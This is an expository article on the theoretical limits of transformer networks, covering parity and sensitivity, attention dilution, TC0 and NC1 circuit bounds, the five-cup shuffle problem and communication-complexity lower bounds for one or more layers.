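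The four-layer network uses ordinary softmax and no normalization, yet its confidence doesn't fall as the input grows. This is consistent with Hahn's result because his bound requires bounded vectors, and the new position encoding includes terms such as i¹⁰, which grow without bound. The score of the right position exceeds all others by an amount that grows like n⁶, so its weight stays close to one. Kolaitis and Sengupta remark that bounds on a network's components limit how far its output can move when the input changes, and this network lacks one of those bounds. It also needs more precision as inputs grow, because constant-precision transformers can compute only functions in AC0, which excludes parity.

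Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that one layer cannot compute parity, so two is the minimum. A counting argument like the one for equality fails here because half of a string contributes only one bit to the parity. They instead use average sensitivity, the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n. For majority on 101 bits it is about 8, because a bit matters only if the other 100 split evenly.

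Once we fix the last bit of the string, each earlier token in a one-layer transformer adds one term to the numerator of the softmax average and one to the denominator, and both terms depend only on that token's bit. Every number attention outputs is therefore a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The feed-forward network and the read-out combine a fixed number of these ratios, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. A 2014 theorem by Daniel Kane implies that the average sensitivity of such a function is at most of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. This is less than n for long enough inputs, whatever the precision or the position encoding. Majority, which one head can compute, has an average sensitivity of order √n, so the bound is almost exact.

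### Why training rarely finds them

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers on parity, with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as their hand-built network, but training failed under every setting they tried. To see why, they took the hand-built network and varied only the weight that computes the fraction of ones. Near the correct value of 1, the error oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent, which follows the local slope of the error, would have great difficulty finding that value.

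Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that the difficulty is not specific to one design. A single bit has little influence on the output of a transformer with moderate weights, unless layer normalization amplifies it. For parity, the average squared amplification, multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the weights, must grow roughly like √n, where n is the input length. So as inputs get longer, either the weights or the amplification must increase. Majority and the first bit of a string have much lower average sensitivity and require no such growth on average.

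Networks that depend on strong amplification are fragile. Hahn and Rofin measure this by moving all the weights, except the position encodings, a tiny distance in a random direction and taking the average squared change in the output. They prove that if a wide network computes parity, outputting +1 for even and −1 for odd, this average is at least close to 1 on long enough inputs, however small the step. The average would be 1 if the disturbed network always output 0, halfway between the two answers.

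A solution to parity is therefore a sharp minimum, a very narrow pit in the error surface. Training has to land almost exactly on it, and a solution that is slightly off can work on short strings but fail on longer ones. This explains how parity can be expressible yet hard to learn. The theorem describes the shape of the error surface, not the path training takes across it, so it doesn't prove that training must fail. It also assumes bounded position encodings, at least one layer normalization and an encoder without a causal mask, so it doesn't cover the four-layer construction of 2026.

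Hahn and Rofin trained encoders on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean, at fixed lengths from 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each combination. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. They also followed 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, and the error dropped to zero just as the sharpness jumped. So encoders can learn parity at a short, fixed length. Because Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that didn't converge, their measurements describe only the solutions that training found, not how often it failed to find one.

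Training also favors low sensitivity on functions other than parity. Hahn and Rofin drew random yes-or-no functions on ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Across all 1,024 strings, the functions the networks learned had lower average sensitivity than the originals. Networks with high sensitivity occupy only a small volume of weight space, so training is less likely to end at one.

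Writing down intermediate results removes the difficulty. If a transformer outputs the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the new bit and the previous result. With this method, sharpness stayed low even at input lengths of about 300.

### Nearly identical vectors in language models

Dilution also occurs in large language models. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied the final vector at the last token, which a language model uses to choose the next token and some systems use as the embedding of the text. They compared a text with a copy that repeats the last token once. If the effect of the position encodings fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the text grows, which they call representational collapse.

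If we add a 1 to the end of a string of n ones, the new token gets about 1/n of the attention weight, and its value is close to the average of the others. At some length, the difference it makes is too small for the number format to represent. The model then has the same final vector for the strings with and without the extra 1, so it can't give them different counts.

Barbero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 7B by asking it how many ones a string contained and comparing the final-layer vectors for strings that differed by a single 1. The difference between the vectors was close to the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. It shrank more slowly for strings of random digits ending in one or two ones. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. The commas work because they break up the repetition. The theorem requires repetition only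 at the end of the text, but the vectors converge faster when the whole text is repetitive.

They also gave copying tasks to Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time. When asked for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit. On counting tasks, errors grew quickly with length, and 100 was by far the most common answer, which suggests the model was guessing a familiar number instead of counting.

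These failures are weaker evidence for the theorem than the Gemma measurements. The theorem concerns a repeated last token, but the 0 at the end of the row is a different token from the 1s before it. Adding a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 also improved the answers considerably. If rewording the question makes the answer correct, the architecture could carry the digit to the final vector, and the original failure came at least partly from the trained model's attention weights. The results also date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

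Barbero and colleagues explain why the position of the zero mattered by counting the paths through which a token can influence the final vector. In a three-layer network with a causal mask and five tokens, 15 paths lead from the first token to the last position, but only one leads from the last token, because that path must stay at the last position in every layer. They prove that a token's influence is at most a constant times the sum, over all its paths, of the product of the attention weights along each path. They call the resulting loss of information over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks.

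The bound fits the observation that models retrieve information more easily from the beginning of a text than from the middle. Models also retrieve information well from near the end, which Barbero and colleagues suggest is due to a learned preference for recent tokens. But an upper bound shows only that early tokens could have more influence, not that they do. The derivation also treats the attention weights as independent of the input and replaces each normalization with a constant. Both simplifications leave out ways a trained model can preserve an important token's influence.

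### Scaling the scores with length

The simplest repair for dilution is to enlarge the gaps between scores as the input grows. Chiang and Cholak multiply every score by the natural logarithm of n. If one token's score was g above all the others before scaling, its weight becomes

nᵍ / (nᵍ + n − 1)

With g = 1 this is just over one half at every length, and with g = 2 it approaches one. With g = 1/2 it still falls, in proportion to 1/√n. The repair therefore works only if training produces a gap of at least 1.

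They tested score scaling on the task of reporting the first bit of a string. In a simple one-layer solution for strings of n tokens, the first token's score must exceed the others by more than ln(n − 1), which is about 2.2 for ten tokens and 6.9 for a thousand. Strings of ten tokens require only the smaller gap, so training on them does not push the network to learn a larger one. Standard transformers trained at length 10 were hardly better than guessing at length 1,000, and those trained at 30, 100 or 300 also made errors. With scaled scores, the networks made no errors at length 1,000 for any training length tested.

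The gain on real text was smaller. For English-to-Vietnamese translation, Chiang and Cholak trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. Scaling raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. When the training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, scaling made no significant difference (32.6 without it, 32.5 with it). The drop from 32 to 11 can't all come from length, because the training set of short sentences also had only a third as many tokens. The smaller training set doesn't explain the one-point gain, though, since both models in that comparison were trained on the same data.

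Scaling the attention scores doesn't help with parity, because sharper attention singles out a few important tokens and parity depends on every token. Hahn and Rofin show that their theorem on sharp minima still holds if the scores in the first layer grow with log n.

Another approach is to adjust the temperature, a number that divides all scores before the softmax, so that a lower temperature gives sharper attention. Veličković and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, choose the temperature from how evenly the weights are spread. If a head's weights are too even, their method lowers the temperature, and it never raises it above the normal value of 1. They first tested this on a small network with a single attention head, which they trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 and report one of its features. They changed only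 the temperature, not the trained weights, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs:

| Items in the set | Standard softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The improvement is statistically significant at every size from 64 upwards, but it never exceeds four percentage points, so most of the loss remains. One reason is that in large sets the wrong item sometimes gets the highest score, and sharper attention then favours that item. For the same reason, switching a trained model to hard attention (a temperature of zero) can reduce its accuracy.

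Adaptive temperature had to be part of training to work well in a full language model. Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B to carry out thirty standard algorithms on inputs written as text. Applying the adaptive temperature only after training did not work well, since many numbers in that benchmark span several tokens and a head shouldn't concentrate on just one. When they also used it during fine-tuning, the model did better than the standard version on nearly all thirty algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, whose written-out inputs take up much of the context window and may exceed the lengths for which they fitted the temperature formula.

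Veličković and colleagues regard adaptive temperature as a stopgap that is still subject to their theorem. They see more promise in attention that doesn't rely fully on softmax. In sigmoid attention, for example, each token's weight depends only on its own score, so additional tokens don't reduce it. But the weights no longer have to add up to a fixed total, which makes it much harder for the network to rank tokens against each other.

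## Which problems does a fixed number of layers rule out?

Sharper attention or a substitute for softmax can reduce dilution, but neither takes a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved this bound for transformers whose numbers have O(log n) bits. The proof allows any function of two hidden states to set the attention weights, so it doesn't depend on softmax.

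### A circuit for each layer

The proof replaces every part of the transformer with a small circuit. Most parts need only a lookup table. Suppose a function takes an input of c log₂ n bits, for some constant c. There are 2^(c log₂ n) = nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can have one AND gate for each input, which outputs one only on that input. Each output bit needs one OR gate, connected to the AND gates of all inputs for which that bit should be one. With NOT gates at the front, the circuit has depth 3. The table's size is polynomial in n, but it can still be large. For n = 1,024 and c = 2, the input has 20 bits and the table has 1,048,576 rows.

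If the width is fixed and each number has O(log n) bits, a hidden state also has O(log n) bits. Table lookups can therefore score a pair of positions, take an exponential, divide two numbers, normalize a vector and run the feed-forward network, all without majority gates.

The sums over all n positions have about n log n input bits, far too many for a table, so the circuit has to count. To add n whole numbers, each at most nᶜ, it first uses a table to convert each number x into nᶜ wires, x of which carry a one. The sum is then the number of ones on all the wires together. For example, 3, 0 and 2 become 111, 000 and 110, which contain five ones. For every k, one gate checks whether at least k wires carry a one (a majority gate can do this if we add enough constant inputs). The sum is the k for which "at least k" is true and "at least k + 1" is false, and a last row of OR gates writes it in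 binary. The circuit adds the absolute values of negative numbers separately and subtracts their total.

Floating-point numbers are harder to add because their exponents can be far apart. Merrill and Sabharwal use an approximate addition that drops very small terms, as real hardware does. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, shows how to round the sum correctly. His circuit groups numbers with nearby exponents and adds each group exactly. The largest group's sum determines the answer unless it falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the next group's sum determines which way to round.

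If D is the depth of the circuit that adds n numbers, one transformer layer needs the following:

| Step | Circuit depth |
|---|---|
| Score every pair of positions | 3 |
| Add up the scores for each position | D |
| Divide each score by that sum and multiply by the other position's vector | 3 |
| Add up the results | D |
| Combine the heads, normalize and apply the feed-forward network | 3 |

The total is 9 + 2D per layer. Looking up the first vectors takes another 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

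3 + (9 + 2D)L

For twelve layers this is 111 + 24D. The circuit computes all positions and all pairs in parallel, so a longer input adds gates but no depth, and the number of gates stays polynomial. That puts the transformer in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a program with O(log n) memory can write out the circuit for any input length n, which makes the circuit family uniform. According to Strobl and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal later strengthened this result by showing that a program can look up any single gate in O(log n) time.

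More precision doesn't change the class. With n bits per number a table would have 2ⁿ rows, so the circuit has to do real arithmetic. Chiang builds on earlier proofs that TC0 circuits can add or multiply n numbers, and divide one by another, even if each number has polynomially many bits. To compute eˣ, his circuit writes x as k ln 2 + r, with r between 0 and ln 2, and uses

eˣ = 2ᵏ (1 + r + r²/2! + r³/3! + …)

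The number of terms it needs grows in proportion to the number of bits. It computes them all in parallel and adds them up.

The bound therefore also holds for soft attention with polynomially many bits. For average-hard attention with fractions as weights and no normalization, Chiang needs no rounding, because the length of the numbers grows by a factor of about n with each layer and is still polynomial after L layers. He also covers exact soft attention, as long as the output always stays at least 2^(−nᵏ) away from the threshold for some fixed k. With fractions as weights, even outputs very close to the threshold qualify, such as that of Chiang and Cholak's two-layer parity network, which shrinks only like 1/n².

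The proof uses little that is specific to transformers. It relies on short vectors, sums over positions and a constant number of rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff, because parallelism also makes large-scale training practical. They present the idea as speculation, and add that the restriction might even help learning, though they have no evidence that it does.

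### Constant precision

If the number of bits stays constant, attention can count only up to a fixed limit. With 16 bits after the binary point, at most 131,072 positions can keep a weight above zero, however long the input is, because the weights add up to one and any weight below 1/131,072 rounds to zero.

A circuit that imitates such a head only has to count up to a fixed limit, so it needs no majority gates. To check for at least three ones, it can use an AND gate for every group of three positions and one OR gate over the AND gates' outputs. A limit of k takes about nᵏ gates. With k = 131,072 this circuit is impractically large, but k is a constant, so its size is formally polynomial and the transformer is in AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such transformers stay in AC0 even if the width grows polynomially and the model writes O(log n) intermediate tokens. These transformers therefore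 cannot compute majority or parity, and this conclusion relies on no unproved assumption.

The argument assumes that the network rounds each attention weight before it averages. If the network instead kept the numerator and denominator exact and rounded only their ratio, one bit would be enough for majority, because rounding the fraction of ones to the nearest whole number gives the answer. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), who round sums only at the end, place constant-precision transformers with certain sinusoidal position encodings inside a counting logic strictly weaker than TC0, as Altabaa and colleagues note.

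### Five cups

The best-known problem that fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision appear unable to solve is the shell game with five cups. Five cups can be rearranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and these rearrangements, combined by doing one after another, form a group called S5. The group's word problem is to decide whether a list of shuffles returns every cup to its starting position. A program that reads the list from left to right needs to remember only the current arrangement, but it takes as many steps as there are shuffles.

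By Barrington's theorem, the cup problem is NC1-complete, meaning that it lies in NC1 and a very simple translation turns any other problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 circuits could solve the cup problem, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

The translation turns a circuit of AND and NOT gates into a list of instructions. (OR gates can be built from the other two.) Each instruction checks one input bit and performs one of two shuffles, depending on the bit's value. Following the whole list leaves the cups where they started if the circuit outputs zero, and moves all five around in a single cycle if it outputs one.

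For a single input bit x, the instruction is to perform a fixed cycle if x is one and do nothing otherwise. For a NOT gate, we take the list for the gate's input and add an instruction that always undoes its cycle. The cups then stay in place if the input was one and move in a cycle if it was zero.

The order of the shuffles matters for the AND gate. Let A be the shuffle that moves the cups from place 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let B move them from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Suppose we have a list that performs A if x is one, and another that performs B if y is one. We run the list for x, then the list for y, then the reverse of the list for x, then the reverse of the list for y.

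If x is zero, all that happens is B followed by its reverse, and the cups end up where they began. The same goes for A if y is zero. If both bits are one, the cups undergo A, B, the reverse of A and the reverse of B. The cup at place 1 goes to 2, back to 1, to 5 and finally to 3. Following the other cups in the same way gives

1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1

This is again a single cycle of all five cups, and it occurs only if x and y are both one. Renaming the places turns it into any other such cycle, so the list can serve as an input to the next gate. Each AND gate uses four lists, so a circuit of depth d becomes at most 4ᵈ shuffles, or about a million at depth 10. An NC1 circuit's depth is proportional to log n, so the number of shuffles is polynomial in n.

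Counting modulo a number is easier because order doesn't matter. Suppose the cups stand in a ring and can only be rotated. Then applying A, B, the reverse of A and the reverse of B always returns the cups to where they started, so the construction for AND gates fails. A TC0 circuit can find the cups' final position by adding up the rotations and taking the remainder. For example, after 1,003 rotations by one place, the five cups have moved by 1,003 mod 5 = 3 places. Parity is the same problem modulo 2.

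With three cups, the order of the shuffles matters, but counting is still enough. Every shuffle of three cups is a rotation, possibly followed by a swap of two particular cups. A swap reverses the direction of all later rotations. The circuit first counts the swaps before each rotation, modulo 2, to determine whether that rotation is added or subtracted. It then sums the signed rotations modulo 3. Four cups take one more round of counting. The method first fails at five cups, because 60 of the 120 shuffles form a group that cannot be broken down into such rounds.

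Chiang draws a more general conclusion from a 1992 theorem by Barrington and colleagues about regular languages, which are the yes-or-no questions that a device with a fixed number of memory states can answer in one pass over the input. By that theorem, every regular language is either NC1-complete or solvable by constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and modular counting gates. Transformers with average-hard attention and suitable position encodings can recognize every regular language that is not NC1-complete, but none that is NC1-complete unless TC0 = NC1.

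The cup problem is hard for a transformer because of the number of sequential steps, not the amount of memory, since 120 states fit in seven bits. Letting the number of layers grow with log n would remove this obstacle. If an embedding model has fixed depth and logarithmic precision, and again assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, no linear head can determine from the embedding of a list of shuffles, at every length, whether the cups are back in place.

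### Formulas, graphs and rules

Evaluating Boolean formulas is also NC1-complete, as Samuel Buss proved in 1987. Chiang gives the example

(0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1)

where ∧ stands for AND, ∨ for OR and ¬ for NOT. The left half is 0, the right half is 1, and the formula is true. Checking that the brackets match is within reach of a fixed-depth transformer. Determining whether a formula of any length and nesting is true is not, unless TC0 = NC1.

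Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that evaluates threshold circuits written out in its input, up to a depth chosen in advance. Their statement that transformers can evaluate Boolean formulas seems to contradict the limit above, but the construction covers only formulas with limited nesting. Deeper formulas need a transformer with more layers.

Other problems are complete for larger classes. L contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory proportional to log n, besides the input itself, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time. Each class in the chain contains the one before it:

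TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

The table lists the two NC1-complete problems and three that Merrill and Sabharwal mention: graph connectivity, the consistency of simple rules, and membership in a grammar. Each problem lies outside TC0 if the class it is complete for is larger than TC0.

| Problem | Complete for | Outside TC0 if |
|---|---|---|
| Do these shuffles restore all five cups? | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Is this Boolean formula true? | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
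| Does a path connect two nodes of an undirected graph? | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Can a set of rules of the form "if a and b, then c" and given facts all hold? | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Does a given context-free grammar generate a given string? | P | TC0 ≠ P |

The assumptions get weaker further down the table. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from L and P, because both contain NC1. Even if TC0 equals NC1, fixed-depth transformers might still be unable to solve graph connectivity. The problem about applying rules shows why one would expect such limits, because one rule may produce the fact that the next rule needs, and such a chain can be as long as the input.

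Merrill and Sabharwal also list solving linear equations Ax = b as complete for P. That is correct only if the entries of x are required to be nonnegative. Without this requirement, fast parallel algorithms can solve the problem, although it is still outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1.

### Tasks the bound allows

TC0 contains many tasks that seem to require a long series of steps, and some surveys wrongly describe these tasks as impossible for fixed-depth transformers. In *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) correctly put transformers with a constant number of layers in uniform TC0 or below. But this bound does not imply any part of their further claim that these transformers cannot "compute multi-digit addition, recognize nested formal languages, or resolve long-range dependencies".

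A circuit can find all the carries in an addition at once, rather than working from right to left as we do at school. Whether a place receives a carry depends on the nearest place to its right where the digits don't add up to 9. If the digits there add up to 10 or more, it receives a carry. In 2,957 + 1,043, the hundreds (9 + 0) and the tens (5 + 4) both add up to 9, so they only pass a carry along. The units (7 + 3) add up to 10, so a carry reaches the thousands and the result is 4,000. A circuit can check this for every place in parallel using only AND, OR and NOT gates, so addition is even in AC0. Once an earlier layer has paired up the digits, an attention head can do the same check by putting its weight on the nearest place to the right whose digits don't add up to 9.

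Brackets can be matched by counting. With one type of bracket, the number of opening brackets minus closing ones must never fall below zero and must be zero at the end. With several types, each closing bracket must also have the same type as the last opening bracket at its level. In the string ( [ ) ], the round closing bracket is at level 2, where the last opening bracket was square, so the string is not correctly nested. Chiang cites Yao and colleagues (2021), who constructed transformers that recognize correctly nested brackets using average-hard attention, and Yang and Chiang (2024), who did so using soft attention. These constructions are compatible with Hahn's theorem about brackets, which limits how confidently a transformer can predict the next bracket.

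Attention connects any two positions within one layer, however far apart they are. Dilution can weaken this connection, but that is a separate problem from depth, and larger attention scores can counteract it.

Yuan and colleagues also describe finite-precision transformers as limited in representing parity and majority, while comparing them to threshold circuits. But threshold circuits can compute both. The limitation does hold for transformers with unique-hard attention, and for constant-precision transformers that round each weight, because both kinds compute only functions in AC0, which excludes parity and majority.

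Multiplication and sorting are also in TC0. Multiplying two n-bit numbers means adding up to n shifted copies of one of them, which is the same kind of sum that attention requires. A circuit can sort a list by counting, for each item, how many others are smaller, which gives the item's place in the sorted list. TC0 circuits can even multiply n whole numbers, although they apparently cannot compose n shuffles of five cups. The difference is again that the order of the factors doesn't matter. The proof takes remainders modulo many small primes and uses logarithms to turn the product into a sum.

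Membership in TC0 doesn't guarantee that an ordinary transformer can perform a task. Altabaa and colleagues report a conjecture that transformers with soft or average-hard attention can't solve some problems in TC0. A TC0 circuit may have n¹⁰ gates, whereas a layer of fixed width compares only n² pairs of positions. The precise version of the conjecture depends on another unproved statement, that larger TC0 circuits can compute more than smaller ones. There are explicit constructions for addition and brackets, but for a task such as multiplying two long numbers, membership in TC0 shows only that the TC0 bound doesn't rule it out.

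The TC0 bound therefore can't explain the mistakes trained models make in long additions. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers trained on short arithmetic problems failed on longer ones. More likely, the models learned a solution that works only at the lengths they were trained on.

### Is TC0 really smaller than NC1?

Nobody has proved it. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, listed the question as open on 10 August 2026. The entry also describes how little would settle the question, and the cup problem helps show why.

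Suppose TC0 circuits with n³ wires (connections between gates) could combine n shuffles into one. We could then cut the list into groups of n^0.1 shuffles and use a small circuit to replace each group with a single shuffle. There are n^0.9 groups and each needs n^0.3 wires, so the first round uses n^1.2 wires. Ten rounds reduce the whole list to one shuffle, with about n^1.2 wires in total and ten times the original depth. Smaller groups bring the exponent as close to 1 as we like. So if someone proved that, for some fixed ε > 0, the cup problem needs at least n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth, no polynomial-size TC0 circuit could solve it, and TC0 would differ from NC1. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký published this argument in 2010.

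The best known lower bounds are too weak to separate TC0 from NC1 because they shrink as depth grows. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) wires to compute the parity of n bits, with c ≈ 2.41. At depth 5 and a million input bits, this is roughly 1.19 million wires. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that if a bound of the same form held for an NC1-complete problem for every c above 1, the two classes would be different.

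Many standard methods for ruling out TC0 circuits fail for a known reason. A proof using them would also yield an efficient test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random ones. TC0 circuits can compute functions that cryptographers believe to be indistinguishable from random, so such a proof would break those functions. Progress is slow even at depth two. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised the lower bound on the number of gates above n² for the first time, and *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) proved that some function needs nearly n³ wires. Both bounds are polynomial, but ruling out TC0 circuits requires a bound that exceeds every polynomial at every constant depth.

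AI systems have since sped up answers to such questions. *Open No More* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. One manuscript proves that randomness adds no power to algorithms with logarithmic memory, a result about the class L, just above NC1. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month, which shows that a conjecture many hardness results relied on can be false.

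The lower bounds proved in November don't settle the question either. AI-written proofs established VP ≠ VNP, meaning that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this gives no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes. OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication also implies that Boolean circuits need slightly more than linear size to check whether all words in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) verified this implication by computer. But a constant-depth circuit can solve this problem by comparing every pair of words, so the problem is in AC0 and can't separate TC0 from NC1.

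Fortnow wrote on 24 November that P versus NP, a much larger question, remains far out of reach for people and machines. But a day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

As of 5 December 2026, nobody had published a proof that TC0 and NC1 are different or that they are equal. At the current pace this could change within months, so the assumption that they differ is worth rechecking before relying on it. A proof that they differ would make the limit on the cup problem unconditional. If they are equal, the TC0 bound would not rule out the cup problem, but ordinary transformers might still be unable to solve it, since they may not be able to compute everything in TC0.

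## Which limits are proved without unproved assumptions?

Several limits hold whether or not TC0 and NC1 are equal. Hahn's theorem for unique-hard attention and the AC0 bound for constant precision both exclude parity without relying on any conjecture. For soft attention with logarithmic precision, most of the unconditional results come from counting the bits that attention can carry from one part of a text to another.

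### How much passes through one layer

Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, each hold part of a text and want to work out what a one-layer transformer outputs at the last position. Bob holds the last token and tells Alice what it is, which fixes the query. As in the comparison of two strings, Alice's tokens now matter only through what they add to the numerator and denominator of each softmax average. With H heads that each output d numbers of p bits, she can tell Bob everything he needs in

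H(d + 1)p

bits. Bob adds his own tokens' share and does the rest of the computation himself, however large the feed-forward network is.

If Bob cannot answer correctly from such a short message, the layer cannot compute the answer either. Counting Alice's possible inputs often proves that Bob can't. Suppose Alice may hold any of 2ᵏ inputs, and for every two of them, Bob could hold an input that makes the correct answers differ. Then she needs a different message for each of her inputs, which takes k bits.

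### Looking up an answer in a second list

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, applied this argument to function composition, which means looking up an entry in one table and using the answer to look up an entry in another. Suppose a text lists the brother of each of n people, then the employer of each of them, and ends with the word "Ann". The task is to name the employer of Ann's brother.

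Alice holds the list of employers and Bob holds everything else, so Bob can easily find the brother. But the query at the last position comes from the word "Ann" alone. The brother's name is in another token, and a single layer has no earlier step in which to fetch it. Alice therefore sends the same message whoever the brother is, and from that message Bob must be able to name the employer of any of the n people. If there are n possible employers, there are nⁿ possible lists, and identifying one takes n log₂ n bits. So a single layer must fail on some input if

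H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

Each layer of GPT-3 had 96 heads, and each head output 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The right side exceeds this when n reaches about 14,400.

Just above that threshold, the layer may be wrong only rarely. But at n = 100,000, Alice's message has about 2 bits per person, while naming one of 100,000 employers takes 16.6 bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that the layer gets at least 82 per cent of randomly chosen cases wrong.

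Two layers avoid the bound because the first can bring the brother's name to the last position and the second can use it as the query. Peng and colleagues also give anecdotal examples of language models failing at composition on short prompts. Their theorem can't explain those failures, because the models had many layers and the prompts were far shorter than the threshold. Peng and colleagues suggest that explaining these failures may require a new theory of communication between parties with limited computing power.

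### Pairs, triples and repeated patterns

Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky used the communication argument in 2023 to compare two tasks that look alike. Each token is a whole number, and the transformer must determine for each one whether adding some token in the text gives zero modulo a number M (the pair task) or whether adding some two tokens does (the triple task).

One small attention head can find pairs. It places each number x on a circle, with the query and key

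q = (cos(2πx/M), sin(2πx/M)),  k = (cos(2πx/M), −sin(2πx/M))

The dot product of the query for x and the key for y is cos(2π(x + y)/M), which is largest when x + y is a multiple of M. Multiplying the scores by a large enough factor puts almost all the weight on a matching token. If there is no match, the weight goes to a blank token whose score is slightly lower than a match's. If M grows no faster than a power of the input length n, the head needs only O(log n) bits of precision.

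Triples are much harder for one layer. To see why, suppose Alice and Bob each hold a set of numbers between 1 and k, and the last token is 1. For each i from 1 to k, Alice writes 3i if i is in her set and 1 if it isn't. Bob writes −3i − 1 or 1 in the same way. If both sets contain i, then

1 + 3i + (−3i − 1) = 0

and if M is larger than 6k + 1, no other combination with the last token gives zero. For example, if Alice has {1, 3} and Bob has {2, 3}, she writes 3, 1, 9 and he writes 1, −7, −10. The last token completes a triple with 9 and −10 because both sets contain 3.

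For any two different sets that Alice might hold, some number is in one but not the other. If Bob holds only that number, the right answers for the two sets differ. Alice therefore needs a different message for each of her 2ᵏ possible sets, which takes k bits. The text has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so H(d + 1)p must be at least k = (n − 1)/2. The GPT-3 layer doesn't meet this bound once the text is longer than about 396,000 tokens.

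Finding triples is a version of the 3SUM problem, which computer scientists long believed to require roughly quadratic time. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that belief in October with an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992) steps. The limit on one layer still holds, because it is proved by counting bits and doesn't depend on any assumption about running time.

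In 2024 Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved a similar bound for the "induction head" task, which is to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurs earlier in a text and the last token is A, the model should output B. Researchers have found attention heads that do this in trained language models.

For the proof, Alice holds k bits, and Bob holds one token before each of them and one at the end. Bob's last token is a question mark, and so is one of his others. The rest are dashes, as in

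– 0 – 1 ? 1 – 0 ?

The answer here is 1, the bit after the earlier question mark. Bob's last token is the same in every case, so Alice doesn't know where that question mark is, and her message must contain all k bits. One layer therefore again needs H(d + 1)p ≥ (n − 1)/2.

A two-layer transformer can solve the task with one head per layer and O(log n) bits. The first layer copies the preceding token into each position. In the second layer, the last position attends to the position whose copied token is a question mark.

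Under all these bounds, a layer can make up for fewer heads or a smaller width with more precision. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that a 2025 paper by Kozachinskiy and colleagues used a variant of the VC dimension to prove a bound for one layer that doesn't depend on precision.

### Several layers with a causal mask

The counting argument fails at the second layer because each of Alice's positions may by then have received its own H(d + 1)p bits from Bob's part. With thousands of positions on each side, the total number of bits exchanged can exceed the number in the whole text.

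Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a way around this for models with a causal mask. Their theorem covers any fixed number of layers L, and its task is a chain of L lookups. The text contains tables z_L, …, z₁, with the largest first, followed by a starting value z₀ and a query w = (w₁, …, w_(L−1)). The network must compute

i₁ = z₁(z₀)
i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁)
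…
i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1))

For L = 2, the question could be who ran Ann's employer in 1998. The text lists who ran each firm each year, then each person's employer, and ends with "Ann" and "1998".

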